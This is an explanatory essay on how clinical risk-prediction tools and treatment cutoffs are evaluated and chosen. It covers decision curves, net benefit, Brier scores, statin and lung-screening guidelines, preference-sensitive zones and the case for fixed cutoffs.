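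If one strategy has the highest net benefit at every reasonable threshold, the choice is robust, and a hospital can adopt that strategy without settling whose threshold is right. To predict whether a prostate cancer had spread to the glands beside the prostate, *Comparison of Three Different Tools for Prediction of Seminal Vesicle Invasion* (2012) compared a yes-or-no rule with two tools that give a probability. Measures of discrimination and average error did not single out a best tool, and the calibration plots disagreed with the discrimination results. But one of the probability tools, the Partin tables, had the highest net benefit at every threshold considered.

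Decision curves can also rule tools out. Vickers and colleagues describe two models for predicting prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. One had better discrimination (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor could not tell from these measures which model to use, or whether to use either. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than doing a biopsy on all these men unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would want their risk to be that high before having a biopsy.

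A perfectly calibrated tool can never do worse than treating everyone or treating no one, because at any threshold each group of patients with the same predicted risk gets the better option. A line that dips below either of these strategies is therefore a sign of miscalibration or chance. In an extreme example from Vickers and colleagues' 2019 guide, every predicted risk is divided by ten. This doesn't change discrimination, because the patients stay in the same order, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told 4% and might decline a biopsy he needs.

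Researchers have to agree on the reasonable range of thresholds before they look at the curve. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) recommends choosing it with clinicians and patient focus groups, and notes that one threshold is unlikely to suit every setting and person. Some researchers have instead found that a model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40%, then advised patients to have treatment at those risks. Vickers and colleagues call this a fundamental misunderstanding. A tool's good performance at a 35% threshold doesn't give patients a reason to adopt that threshold.

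### When the curves cross

Suppose the same clinic could use a blood test instead. The result is either positive or negative, and it is positive for 60 of the 100 sick people and 27 of the 900 healthy ones. The test's net benefit is 0.059 at a 5% threshold and 0.053 at 20%. The tool is better for people at 5% and the blood test is better for people at 20%, so their net benefit lines cross between those thresholds.

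If the clinic can offer both, it can ask patients about their values and use whichever is better for each patient. If it can offer only one, Vickers and colleagues would usually conclude that the tool's benefit is unproven, or that the tool is useful only where most patients' preferences fall in a particular range.

Sometimes the clinic can fix the problem by correcting the tool. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, propose adding a line that shows the net benefit a tool could reach if someone recalibrated its risks. At each threshold, the analyst tries every cutoff on the tool's score and keeps the highest net benefit. In their simulated data, recalibration would have improved a model substantially at thresholds between 10% and 60%. In a small dataset, some of the apparent improvement will be luck, because the analyst has picked the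 best of many cutoffs after seeing the outcomes.

### The probability that a tool is best

Each line is estimated from a limited number of patients, so two lines can be in the wrong order by chance. Even if a hospital should choose the strategy with the higher estimate today, it may want to know how likely that strategy is to be the best.

*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* describes software that estimates the probability that each strategy has the highest net benefit at a given threshold. Net benefit at that threshold depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. The program starts with all values of these three quantities equally likely, unless the user has better information, and updates those probabilities with the data. It then draws thousands of combinations of the three values, calculates every strategy's net benefit for each combination, and counts how often each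 strategy comes first.

The worked example compares ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, with a hypothetical test that has 81% sensitivity and 88% specificity. It uses data on 2,403 women, 980 of whom had cancer.

| Threshold | Closest rival to ADNEX | ADNEX's advantage in net benefit (95% range) | Probability that ADNEX is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Treating everyone | 0.014 (0.009 to 0.018) | Over 99.9% |
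| 41% | The hypothetical test | 0.003 (−0.014 to 0.019) | 74% |

At 6%, the difference between the two lines is known much more precisely than the height of either, because both rise and fall together with the prevalence. The overlap between their separate ranges therefore does not by itself put their order in doubt. The advantage of 0.014 is equivalent to one extra cancer found and treated for every 71 women, without any extra needless operations. ADNEX is worth using at this threshold if the benefit of that one treatment outweighs the burden of running it on 71 women.

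At 41%, the test has a 26% probability of being better. A hospital that already uses the test and would have to pay to install ADNEX could reasonably wait for more data, but one that has neither should choose ADNEX if the two cost the same. However, 41% is the prevalence in these data, and the misclassification costs used for ADNEX put the threshold near 6%. The ranking is therefore most uncertain at the threshold relevant to the fewest patients.

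These probabilities leave out applicability uncertainty, the doubt about using the tool in a different hospital. Vickers and colleagues mention an extension that combines data from several centres to estimate the probability that a tool would be the best option in a new one. That probability can be close to 100% even when the ranges around the lines are wide.

### Turning the curve into one number

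If the decision curves cross and the clinic can afford only one option, it has to weigh a gain for people at one threshold against a loss for people at another. An obvious method is to average net benefit over everyone's thresholds, which amounts to taking a weighted area under each decision curve. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) object in *The continuous net benefit* that this average rests on an assumption nobody had pointed out. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so averaging it across people assumes that correct treatment is worth the same to all of them and that they differ only in how much needless treatment harms them.

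Choosing a tool raises the same problem as Ruth and Paul's pooled cutoff. Suppose half the clinic's patients have a 5% threshold and half have a 20% threshold. Before averaging, we multiply each net benefit by (1 − t)/t if we hold the harm equal for everyone, or by 1 − t if we hold the sum of benefit and harm equal, where t is the patient's threshold. The figures are per 1,000 patients, and each row has its own unit.

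| What the average treats as equal for everyone | Tool | Blood test | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit | 54.3 | 55.9 | Blood test |
| The harm | 750 | 663 | Tool |
| The sum of benefit and harm | 48.8 | 49.1 | Blood test, barely |

The choice of unit affects the result only because the patients' thresholds differ.

The last row corresponds to the cost curve, a graph that computer scientists developed for the same purpose. It plots expected loss, so the lowest line is best. Millard and colleagues concentrate on one version, the Brier curve, in which the loss from one false positive plus the loss from one false negative is the same at every threshold. They prove that the best model at any given threshold is the same on the Brier curve as on the decision curve. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, a common measure of prediction error equal to the average squared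 difference between predicted risk and outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). Ranking models by Brier score therefore means averaging over every threshold from 0 to 100%, including any that nobody holds.

Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score in 2017 for averaging over all thresholds, since doctors deciding on a biopsy might consider only those between 5% and 20%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) respond by averaging only over a chosen range, from a to b. Their method raises any predicted risk below a to a and lowers any above b to b, then calculates the squared errors. It then subtracts the error that a perfect prediction would have after the same adjustment. With a range of 5% to 20%, a prediction of 1% counts the same as one of 4%, because everyone with a threshold in that range would decline treatment at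 either risk.

The choice of threshold range can change which model ranks best. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk for decisions about tamoxifen, a preventive drug for which authorities have proposed thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. One model used a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, and they had adjusted its training for a threshold of 2%. Over the whole scale it had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it had the best, 0.000545 against 0.000662. It would be a poor choice for a woman who wants tamoxifen only at a much higher risk, and its risk estimates may be unsuitable to quote to any patient. The scores compare the models only with each other, so a clinic would still need to compare the best one with giving the drug to everyone or to no one.

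Flores and colleagues defend holding the sum of benefit and harm constant by considering what patients disagree on. Suppose that untreated disease is equally bad for everyone, and that treatment is the same burden whether or not the patient is ill. Someone who minds the side effects more then loses more from needless treatment and gains less from necessary treatment, by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. In prostate cancer, for example, men may agree on the value of survival but disagree about living with the side effects. Holding only the benefit constant would ignore that a man who hates the side effects also suffers them when the treatment saves his life.

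Millard and colleagues reply that the assumption holds only in special cases. A younger man has more years to gain from an early diagnosis of prostate cancer and a lower risk of complications from a biopsy. The sum of benefit and harm stays constant across ages only if each extra year of age reduces the benefit by exactly as much as it increases the harm. They consider the assumption behind averaged net benefit even harder to satisfy. It may hold for two drugs against fractures, one more effective and more expensive, but only if the extra cost exactly offsets the extra effect.

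### Weights that include the stakes

A fair average across thresholds has to account for how much is at stake for the people who hold each threshold, as well as how many of them there are. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine two equal groups with nearly the same thresholds, 10% and 11%. Treatment does little good or harm in the first group, but the second group consists of frail patients who could gain or lose a great deal. An average that weights the groups equally gives decisions that hardly matter as much weight as decisions about life and death.

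Their alternative, the continuous net benefit, adds up results across all thresholds as

NB_cont = ∫ ω(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)] dt

Here TP(t) and FP(t) are the shares of the population that are true and false positives at threshold t. The weight ω is 1/(1/B + 1/H), where B and H are the benefit and harm for the people or treatments at that threshold, so it is large only if both are large. Since ω/t equals B and ω/(1 − t) equals H, the formula adds up actual benefits and harms. When thresholds vary between patients, ω is also multiplied by the share of people who hold each threshold. Someone must still state B and H for each threshold in a common unit such as QALYs, so the formula still depends on a comparison between people, but the analyst has to make it openly.

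Some familiar measures of error are special cases of weighting the thresholds. A weight of t(1 − t) ranks models exactly as the Brier score does. A constant weight ranks them by likelihood, which statisticians usually maximise when they fit a model. A team that picks its model by likelihood has therefore chosen how much each threshold matters, probably without discussing it.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the method on two models of heart disease risk. One used only age, sex, smoking and existing heart disease, and the other used more predictors. They assumed that people's thresholds for taking a statin averaged 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that statins worked better for some people than for others. The model with more predictors scored 7.8 average true positives per 100 people, the simpler model 7.1 and treating everyone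 3.9. The gap of 0.7 between the models was the same as when everyone had a threshold of 10%, so using the single average did not change the choice of model. The researchers recommend using it alongside the decision curve, and using different tools for different groups when doctors can tell the groups apart.

### When the threshold goes with how well the tool works

Averages across thresholds also assume that a patient's threshold is unrelated to how well the tool works for that patient. Each point on an ordinary decision curve depends on the same assumption when patients' thresholds differ. For example, the net benefit at 20% is calculated from the tool's errors among all patients, although only some have a threshold of 20%.

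Suppose that the people with 20% thresholds in the invented clinic are mostly frail, and that their other illnesses raise the tool's predictions. Among 1,000 of them, 100 have the disease, and a 20% cutoff selects 60 people with the disease and 260 without it for treatment. The net benefit is 0.060 − 0.260/4 = −0.005, so this group would be better off if nobody were treated. The curve for the whole clinic shows a net benefit of 0.0375 at the 20% threshold, which is meant to describe these patients, so a hospital that relied on the curve would harm them.

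Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues accept that the assumption is often unreasonable, since patients with high thresholds are likely to differ in other ways, but they need it because studies rarely record patients' thresholds. A hospital can check part of the problem by drawing separate curves for groups such as frail patients. Vickers and colleagues describe a fuller analysis, in which researchers ask study participants about their preferences and calculate the result from their answers.

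### One tool, but still no single cutoff

A decision curve compares tools assuming that each patient is treated according to their own threshold. That assumption fails if a hospital adopts the best tool and then builds one cutoff into its software. Suppose the invented tool flags 80 of the sick and 200 of the healthy at a cutoff of 10%. Using that cutoff for patients with a 20% threshold lowers the tool's net benefit from 0.0375 to 0.030, a loss of a fifth. For patients with a 5% threshold, net benefit falls only from 0.071 to 0.069. Even with the single cutoff, the tool is still better than treating everyone or no one in both groups.

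The curve also does not settle whether to treat a contested patient. If the tool is best at every threshold from 5% to 20%, the hospital can adopt it without asking anyone's preferences, but the right decision for a woman with a predicted risk of 12% still depends on her preferences. Her predicted risk also depends on the tool, since another with the same net benefit might put it at 4%.

Vickers and colleagues say that decision curves are a research tool and that doctors should not consult them in the clinic, just as they do not look up a drug's trial results each time they prescribe it. They expect the doctor and patient to use the chosen tool in a shared decision, which still needs a threshold. If a model gives a man a 40% risk of cancer, he cannot use that number to decide on a biopsy when nobody knows whether it is high enough to justify one.

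## Cutoffs that vary with the setting and the patient

A hospital with a good prediction tool still has to decide at what risk to act. Some guideline panels now let the cutoff differ between groups of patients. Others leave a range of risks open for discussion, and a few researchers have tried to help each patient work out their own threshold.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

Osteoporosis guidelines differ on whether the treatment cutoff should depend on age. For people whose bone density is low but not in the osteoporosis range, American guidelines recommend drugs at a ten-year risk of major fracture of 20%, whatever their age. The British cutoff rises from about 7% at age 50 to about 20% at age 70 and then stays there. The British panel sets it at the risk of a woman of the same age who has already broken a bone. It reasons that since doctors agree on treating such women, they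 should also treat others whose risk is as high.

A flat 20% cutoff would exclude nearly all women of 50, including many who have already had a fracture. But the British rule can treat a woman of 50 with a 10% risk while excluding a woman of 70 with a 15% risk. If the drug prevents the same share of fractures and has the same side effects in both, the older woman has more to gain over the next ten years. Under the threshold formula, the cutoff should rise with age only if harm grows faster than benefit. Yebyo and colleagues found this for statins, because the side effects became more common with age.

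Other group rules exist because doctors can't rely on the risk estimate. NICE tells doctors in England to offer a statin to people with chronic kidney disease, and to most adults with type 1 diabetes, without calculating a QRISK3 score. The committee had too little evidence that the score works for these patients, because nobody had tested it in people other than those used to build it. QRISK3 also stops at age 84, so NICE tells doctors to consider a statin for anyone older and to look out for reasons against it, such as frailty. These rules replace an unreliable p with a judgement that the whole group is at high risk, but patients within the group still differ in their values as much as before.

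A hospital's resources can also change the cutoff. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* studies models that alert staff to patients who may need palliative care, and varies both how many alerts staff can handle and how bad a missed patient is compared with a needless alert. It found that on one hospital's medical wards, usual care was better than any model if staff accepted alerts for about 15% of patients and the two errors were equally bad. One model became the better choice if staff accepted alerts for only about 11%, which meant a higher risk cutoff, or if they accepted alerts for about 15% but three missed patients were as bad as five needless alerts.

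When capacity is short, the cutoff is a poor guide to anyone's threshold. The invented tool in the section on decision curves flags 150 of every 1,000 patients at a 20% cutoff, so a clinic that can treat only 150 ends up with that cutoff whatever its patients want. Treating the patients with the highest risks first also may not do the most good. Someone with a 22% risk and a 20% threshold would be treated before someone with a 15% risk and a 5% threshold, but the second person gains more from treatment on all three scales used earlier for Ruth and Paul.

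### Leaving a band for discussion

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel, grades screening tests and preventive drugs for people without symptoms. Its *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022) covers people aged 40 to 75 who smoke or have diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal cholesterol. If their ten-year cardiovascular risk is at least 10%, clinicians should "prescribe a statin" (grade B). If it is between 7.5% and 10%, clinicians should "selectively offer" one (grade C), according to USPSTF's summary for clinicians. In its public announcement, *Statin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), USPSTF advises people in this group to decide with their healthcare professional. For people aged 76 and over, the panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against starting a statin.

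The 10% cutoff affects what people pay. Most American insurers must cover services with a grade of A or B at no charge to the patient, so a person with an estimated risk of 10.1% is entitled to a free statin while a person at 9.9% is not, although no risk model is precise enough to distinguish them.

The band also depends on the risk equations in use when it was set. PREVENT appeared after the 2022 statement, and a person with a 12% risk under the older equations scores about 6 to 7% on PREVENT. A doctor who applied the Task Force's cutoffs to PREVENT scores would therefore not discuss a statin with some people whom the panel wanted treated. The Task Force has had little chance to update its advice. Its November 2026 meeting was the first since March 2025 to take up recommendations, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), and the drafts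 on its first day concerned cervical cancer, alcohol and perinatal depression. Eight of the members were new, and HHS announced their appointments in *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026).

A band 2.5 percentage points wide is narrow compared with the uncertainties. Adding patients' general practice to QRISK3 spread their estimates more widely than that, and statin thresholds vary even more. To catch every contested case, a band would have to cover all reasonable thresholds, plus a margin on each side for error in the risk estimate. If thresholds run from 5% to 20% and an estimate can be 3 points out, the band would run from 2% to 23%. A panel might not want to publish a band that wide, since so few people would get firm advice. The 2026 American lipid guideline has an optional band of 3 to 5%, which is narrower than the Task Force's.

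Patient Care's *USPSTF updated guidance on statin use in primary CVD prevention* quotes an editorial by Neil Stone, Philip Greenland and Scott Grundy on the 2022 statement, which said that guideline panels disagree about the cutoffs. The panels also disagree about how doctor and patient should decide in the frequent cases where the risk estimate leaves the choice uncertain.

### Two exceptions to the British cutoff

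NICE uses a single cutoff but allows two exceptions. It recommends that doctors offer 20 mg of atorvastatin, a common statin, to people with a QRISK3 score of 10% or more. Below 10%, it says doctors should not rule out the drug just because of the score if the person has "an informed preference for taking a statin" or if there is concern that the score underestimates the risk. The first exception is for people whose threshold is lower than the cutoff, and the second is for people whose true risk may be higher than their score. NICE lists groups whose risk such scores may underestimate, including people treated for HIV, people who have recently stopped smoking and people with severe mental illness or autoimmune disease.

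Both exceptions lead to more treatment. Anyone above 10% can refuse the drug, and the doctor should then record the choice and offer to reassess the risk later. But the guidance has no matching exception for a score that is too high, although the committee noted that QRISK3 can overestimate risk when doctors leave fields blank. Pate and colleagues found that a better model would have moved millions of people below 10%, which suggests that such an exception would matter.

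The committee kept the 10% cutoff because only about half of the people above it were taking a cholesterol-lowering drug, and it expected more benefit from persuading the rest than from offering statins to people at lower risk. It kept the cutoff despite evidence that statins are cost-effective at lower risks too. The 10% therefore mainly directs the effort of general practices and was not chosen as the point where benefit and harm balance.

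A treatment worth offering at 10% risk can also be worth taking at 5%. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reports NICE's estimate that if 1,000 people with a 5% risk took a statin for ten years, about 20 of them would avoid heart disease or a stroke. If avoiding one is worth 2 QALYs, as in the earlier example, the benefit is 0.004 QALYs per person per year, or about a day and a half of perfect health. Ignoring side effects, the statin is worth taking only for people who mind a daily pill less than losing a day and a half of perfect health each year. NICE's first exception allows these people to have the drug if they know enough to ask for it.

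### Working out where preferences matter

Panels usually choose a discussion band by judgement, but Caverly, Cao and colleagues (2018) calculated one in *Identifying Patients for Whom Lung Cancer Screening Is Preference-Sensitive*. Low-dose CT scans can find lung cancer early, but they also find many harmless spots that lead to more scans and sometimes to biopsies. At the time, the Task Force recommended yearly scans for people aged 55 to 80 who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years and had not quit more than 15 years earlier. The researchers wanted to identify the people in this group whose decision depends on how much they dislike being screened.

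Applied Radiology's *Patient preference impact on LDCT lung cancer screening* describes a simulation of a million such people. The model works like the one for anticoagulants, comparing each person's lifetime QALYs with and without three yearly scans. It used data from two large trials and a national cancer registry, and estimated each person's lung cancer risk with a published equation. In the simulation, the scans reduced lung cancer deaths by 22.7%.

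The researchers then repeated the calculation for people with different feelings about screening, subtracting between 0.0365 and 3.65 days of perfect health for its burden, according to AuntMinnie's *3 steps to personalized CT lung cancer screening*. The decision does not depend on preferences for a person who gains from screening at both ends of this range, but a person who gains at one end and loses at the other is in what the researchers call the preference-sensitive zone.

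| Yearly risk of lung cancer | Average gain per 100,000 people | Average gain per person | With a strong dislike of screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3% | 830 QALYs | 3 days | Net harm |
| 0.3% to 1.3% | 3,500 QALYs | 13 days | Net benefit |

The averages roughly explain why the result changes, since a dislike worth 3.65 days can outweigh an average gain of three days but not one of 13. Life expectancy also matters, because people who will soon die of something else gain little from finding a cancer early. The final zone included everyone with a yearly risk below 0.3% or a life expectancy below 10.5 years. The remaining 53% of eligible people gained from the scans even if they strongly disliked them. That held when the researchers raised the share of false alarms to 60% and the share of harmless cancers among those found to 15%.

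People can therefore fall outside the zone on either side. Tanner Caverly, the lead author, thinks doctors should firmly recommend screening to the high-benefit half. According to the University of Michigan's *To Scan or Not to Scan*, people with both a low risk and a short life expectancy should not have the scans at all. People with a yearly risk above 1.3% are also in the zone, because the causes of their high risk, such as age and heavy smoking, usually shorten their lives in other ways. A higher risk does not always mean a stronger case for screening, so a single risk cutoff would misjudge many of these people even if they all had the same values.

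The zone's boundaries depend on the model's structure and on the range of dislike for scans that the researchers considered likely, so someone who dreads scans more than that could reasonably decline whatever their risk. The simulation covered only three yearly scans, and longer screening might change the balance. It also varied preferences while taking each person's estimated risk as given. The researchers acknowledge that other lung cancer risk equations would classify people differently. A smoker at 0.32% on one equation might be at 0.25% on another and move into the zone. To be sure that a decision is robust, a doctor would also have to check it across the range of risk estimates.

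### The zones in the clinic

Caverly's team turned the simulation into an online tool that places each patient on a scale from yellow, where the decision depends on preferences, to green, where the doctor should encourage screening. Caverly, Wiener and colleagues then followed 9,904 eligible patients at six US veterans' hospitals that had adopted the tool (*Prediction-Augmented Shared Decision-Making and Lung Cancer Screening Uptake*, 2024). The tool put 52% of them in the preference-sensitive group.

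Before the hospitals had the tool, high-benefit patients were no more likely to have a scan than the others. By the last month of the study, the estimated chance of having a scan was 24.8% for high-benefit patients and 15.8% for patients in the preference-sensitive group, a difference of 9 percentage points (range 1.6 to 16.5). Screening became more common in both groups.

The study was not a randomised trial, and the hospitals were also expanding lung screening in other ways at the time. Those other programmes could explain the general rise, but they are less likely to explain why it was larger among high-benefit patients, whom doctors can't easily identify without a calculator. The researchers recruited eight hospitals but left out two that hardly used the tool, so the results describe places where staff took it up. Screening coordinators did much of the work, and few primary care doctors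 used the tool regularly. The study also didn't record what patients wanted, so the lower rate in the preference-sensitive group could mean that people there were choosing for themselves or that their doctors pushed less hard.

Schulenberg, Dorin and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter form of the conversation in *Feasibility and acceptability of an everyday patient-centered discussion model for primary care*. The doctor first makes a recommendation suited to the patient's zone, then briefly describes the main pros and cons, and finally makes clear that the patient decides. Ten doctors tried this with 23 patients who were due to decide about lung screening or stronger blood pressure treatment. The conversations averaged 3.6 minutes, although one lasted more than ten.

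In the preference-sensitive zone, the suggested wording describes two kinds of person. One does not mind taking another pill if it lowers the risk of a heart attack even a little, and the other wants one only if it helps a lot. The patient says which description fits, so the clinician can ask about the patient's threshold without using a number.

The pilot was small, and most of the patients already trusted their doctor. All four lung screening patients were in the high-benefit zone, so none of the screening conversations involved a close decision, which is harder to discuss. Patients with a close decision most need to hear the pros and cons, but in four of ten appointments the doctor covered them only partly or not at all. For lung screening, Schulenberg and colleagues put the zone boundary at 16.2 days of life gained, following earlier modelling. For blood pressure, they treated a ten-year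 risk of 7.5 to 19.9% as preference-sensitive because national guidelines use those figures. That does not show that reasonable preferences change the decision everywhere in that range, or only there.

### Turning a risk into a question

A doctor can also ask about the patient's threshold directly, without a simulation. Pauker and Kassirer's rule is to treat when p·B is greater than (1 − p)·H. Dividing both sides by p·H gives

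B/H > (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side depends only on the risk, so the doctor can calculate it and ask whether missing the disease would be at least that many times as bad as treating needlessly.

| Probability of disease | How many times as bad must missing it be? |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 6% | about 16 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

The original method needs a number for every outcome to calculate a threshold, while this version needs only a yes or no answer. For example, a healthy woman of 35 has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is about 6%. Treating her now is worthwhile only if failing to prevent an infection would be at least 16 times as bad as giving her antibiotics she did not need. That is hard to believe because she can start antibiotics if symptoms appear, and the usual advice is to wait. Antibiotics also encourage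 resistant bacteria, which harm other people. Her own answer would not account for that harm, so guideline writers have a reason to require a higher ratio than she would.

The question also works for a range of risks. For the contested patient at 8–15%, the required ratio is between 5.7 and 11.5, so she needs a better risk estimate only if her answer falls between those two figures.

The wording can mislead, because B is the gain from treatment, not the severity of the disease. In the ovarian example, B is 16 times the harm of a needless operation because treatment cuts the loss from a cancer from 95 to 15. If surgery cut the loss only to 85, B would be 10, or twice the harm, and surgery would be wrong at a 20% risk, where B has to be at least 4 times the harm. A patient who thought only about how terrible the cancer is would say yes in both cases. The doctor therefore has to ask how much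 worse off she would be if she had the cancer and missed the treatment.

For preventive drugs, the question put to patients has to compare events. At a 7.1% risk of another clot, rivaroxaban prevents about 5.8 clots and causes 4.8 extra bleeds per 100 patients. The drug is worth taking if the patient considers a clot at least five-sixths as bad as a bleed. Most people can judge that more easily than they can answer a question about utilities.

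### What decision aids achieve

Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and help people consider what matters to them. NICE's decision aid on statins, *CVD risk assessment and reduction including lipid modification Patient decision aid*, shows how many people a statin would help out of 100 with a 20% risk. It also states that nobody can know what will happen to a particular person.

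The largest summary of the evidence on decision aids is the Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues. Its 2024 edition covers 209 randomised trials with about 108,000 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who had usual care. They were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, although only 21 trials measured this. The 2017 edition found no clear difference in people's health afterwards.

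Better health is a doubtful test of whether the aids work for these decisions. When two options are close, moving people from one to the other changes average health very little. The aids help by matching each option with the people who prefer it, which a general measure of health does not record. Matching is therefore the result that matters most here, but the evidence on it is less certain than the evidence on knowledge, because the researchers in each trial have to decide for themselves which choice fits a person's stated values.

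A single trial can also fail to show that a decision aid reduces decisional conflict, which is how unsure and unsupported people feel about a choice. *Lung Cancer Screening Decision Aid Designed for a Primary Care Setting* randomised 140 people and measured decisional conflict on a scale from 0 to 100. A month later the two groups scored 25.7 and 29.9, too small a difference to rule out chance. The people who used the aid knew more about screening and were no more anxious.

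### The case for one fixed cutoff

Supporters of a fixed cutoff can accept these points about risks and thresholds and still argue that a rule slightly wrong for many people may work better than a theoretically correct procedure that busy clinics carry out badly. A fixed cutoff saves time, auditors can check it, and it gives people with the same risk the same care.

Suppose that Ruth and Paul, who both have a 20% risk, arrive at a hospital in an emergency and the doctor does not know which of them has which threshold. On the scale that gives them equal harms, treating both immediately is the best single policy. Asking first is better still, unless the delay would destroy more than 30% of Ruth's benefit from treatment. A short question rarely causes such a loss, but it can when treatment is urgent, and some patients cannot answer at all. Emergencies also tend to make decisions more robust.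 When hospital patients with suspected tuberculosis were unstable, for example, clinicians' thresholds fell close to zero, so a cutoff of a few percent would be wrong for few of these patients. A fixed rule suits such cases well, as long as the hospital stops using it once the patient is stable.

Workload is a stronger objection in ordinary practice. Schulenberg and colleagues cite figures showing that a full discussion of one decision takes 11.6 minutes on average, while primary care doctors usually have less than five for any preventive topic. Full discussions with all 9,904 veterans would have taken about 1,900 hours, compared with about 600 for the short version at 3.6 minutes each. A cutoff can reduce the work further if it decides only who gets a conversation. NICE also uses 10% this way, asking practices to estimate risks from existing records and to invite people above that figure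 first for a full assessment.

A required discussion can also keep people from care they would want. Since 2015, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has paid for lung screening only after a counselling visit, a rule it does not apply to breast or colon cancer screening. Mulshine, Yankelevitz and Pyenson argue in *Concerns Related to Benefits and Harms of Real-World Shared Decision-Making* that the visit adds a burden without evidence that it helps, and could make access less equal. Only 15 to 20% of eligible Americans are scanned each year, according to European Medical Journal's *Lung Cancer Screening*, which also describes an editorial that questions using complex risk models to choose whom to screen. Richard Hoffman and colleagues defend the visit in AuntMinnie's *How useful is shared decision-making for lung cancer screening?* because people weigh the benefits and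 harms differently, which matters more now that the Task Force's recommendation includes people at lower risk.

The 2018 simulation suggests that each side is right about a different part of the eligible population. For the 53% who benefit whatever their preferences, a compulsory discussion of values is mostly an obstacle, and a firm recommendation would be enough. For the others, Hoffman's argument holds. American chest physicians proposed a similar division in 2021, keeping simple rules based on age and smoking to decide eligibility and using the predicted risk to shape the conversation.

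Equal treatment seems to favour a fixed cutoff. *Factors Associated With Declining Lung Cancer Screening After Discussion With a Physician* found that which doctor and which hospital offered the scan explained more of the variation in veterans' decisions than the patients' own characteristics did. When guidelines leave a decision open, the doctor's threshold can replace the patient's. A cutoff removes this unfairness, but it gives Ruth and Paul the same care when only one of them should have it. Asking every patient the same question in the same words would also treat them equally, but it would require training and supervision. A health service that cannot provide them may be fairer with a single number.

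Auditors can easily check whether a doctor followed a cutoff, and a patient who was refused treatment can point to it. Discussions can also be checked, though less easily. NICE's *Discussing risks and benefits of statins for primary prevention*, a quality standard for people with a risk of 10% or more, measures whether the discussion took place, not whether the patient received a prescription. A prescribing target would count an informed refusal as a failure. However, a recorded discussion may have been a poor one, and many discussions are never recorded. Of the 8,820 veterans in the 2024 study who never had a scan, 6,178 had no documented conversation about it. Where coverage depends on a cutoff, as with free care under American insurance, somebody has to set one, and a panel can at most set it low enough to include everyone who might reasonably want the treatment.

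The last argument is that patients' stated preferences are too noisy to act on. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, people chose between hypothetical screening programmes, and the results suggested that the consistency of their answers differed between the two samples and between versions of the questionnaire. For patients like Ruth and Paul, a single policy can be the better choice if more than one answer in six is wrong.

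Random errors are less damaging than that suggests, because thresholds usually vary gradually and most wrong answers come from people whose decision is close. At a 20% risk, someone who thinks missing the disease is 16 times as bad as needless treatment would have to understate that ratio fourfold before declining by mistake. Someone whose true ratio is 5 might easily decline by mistake, but would lose little. Errors that push everyone the same way are worse. A doctor who always describes the side effects first, or a leaflet that shows only the relative reduction in risk, can shift the answers of a whole clinic's patients, and repeating the question will not reveal the bias. Where a clinic cannot control how its staff ask, a fixed cutoff with a right to opt out, roughly NICE's approach to statins, is probably safer than a threshold drawn from a single conversation.
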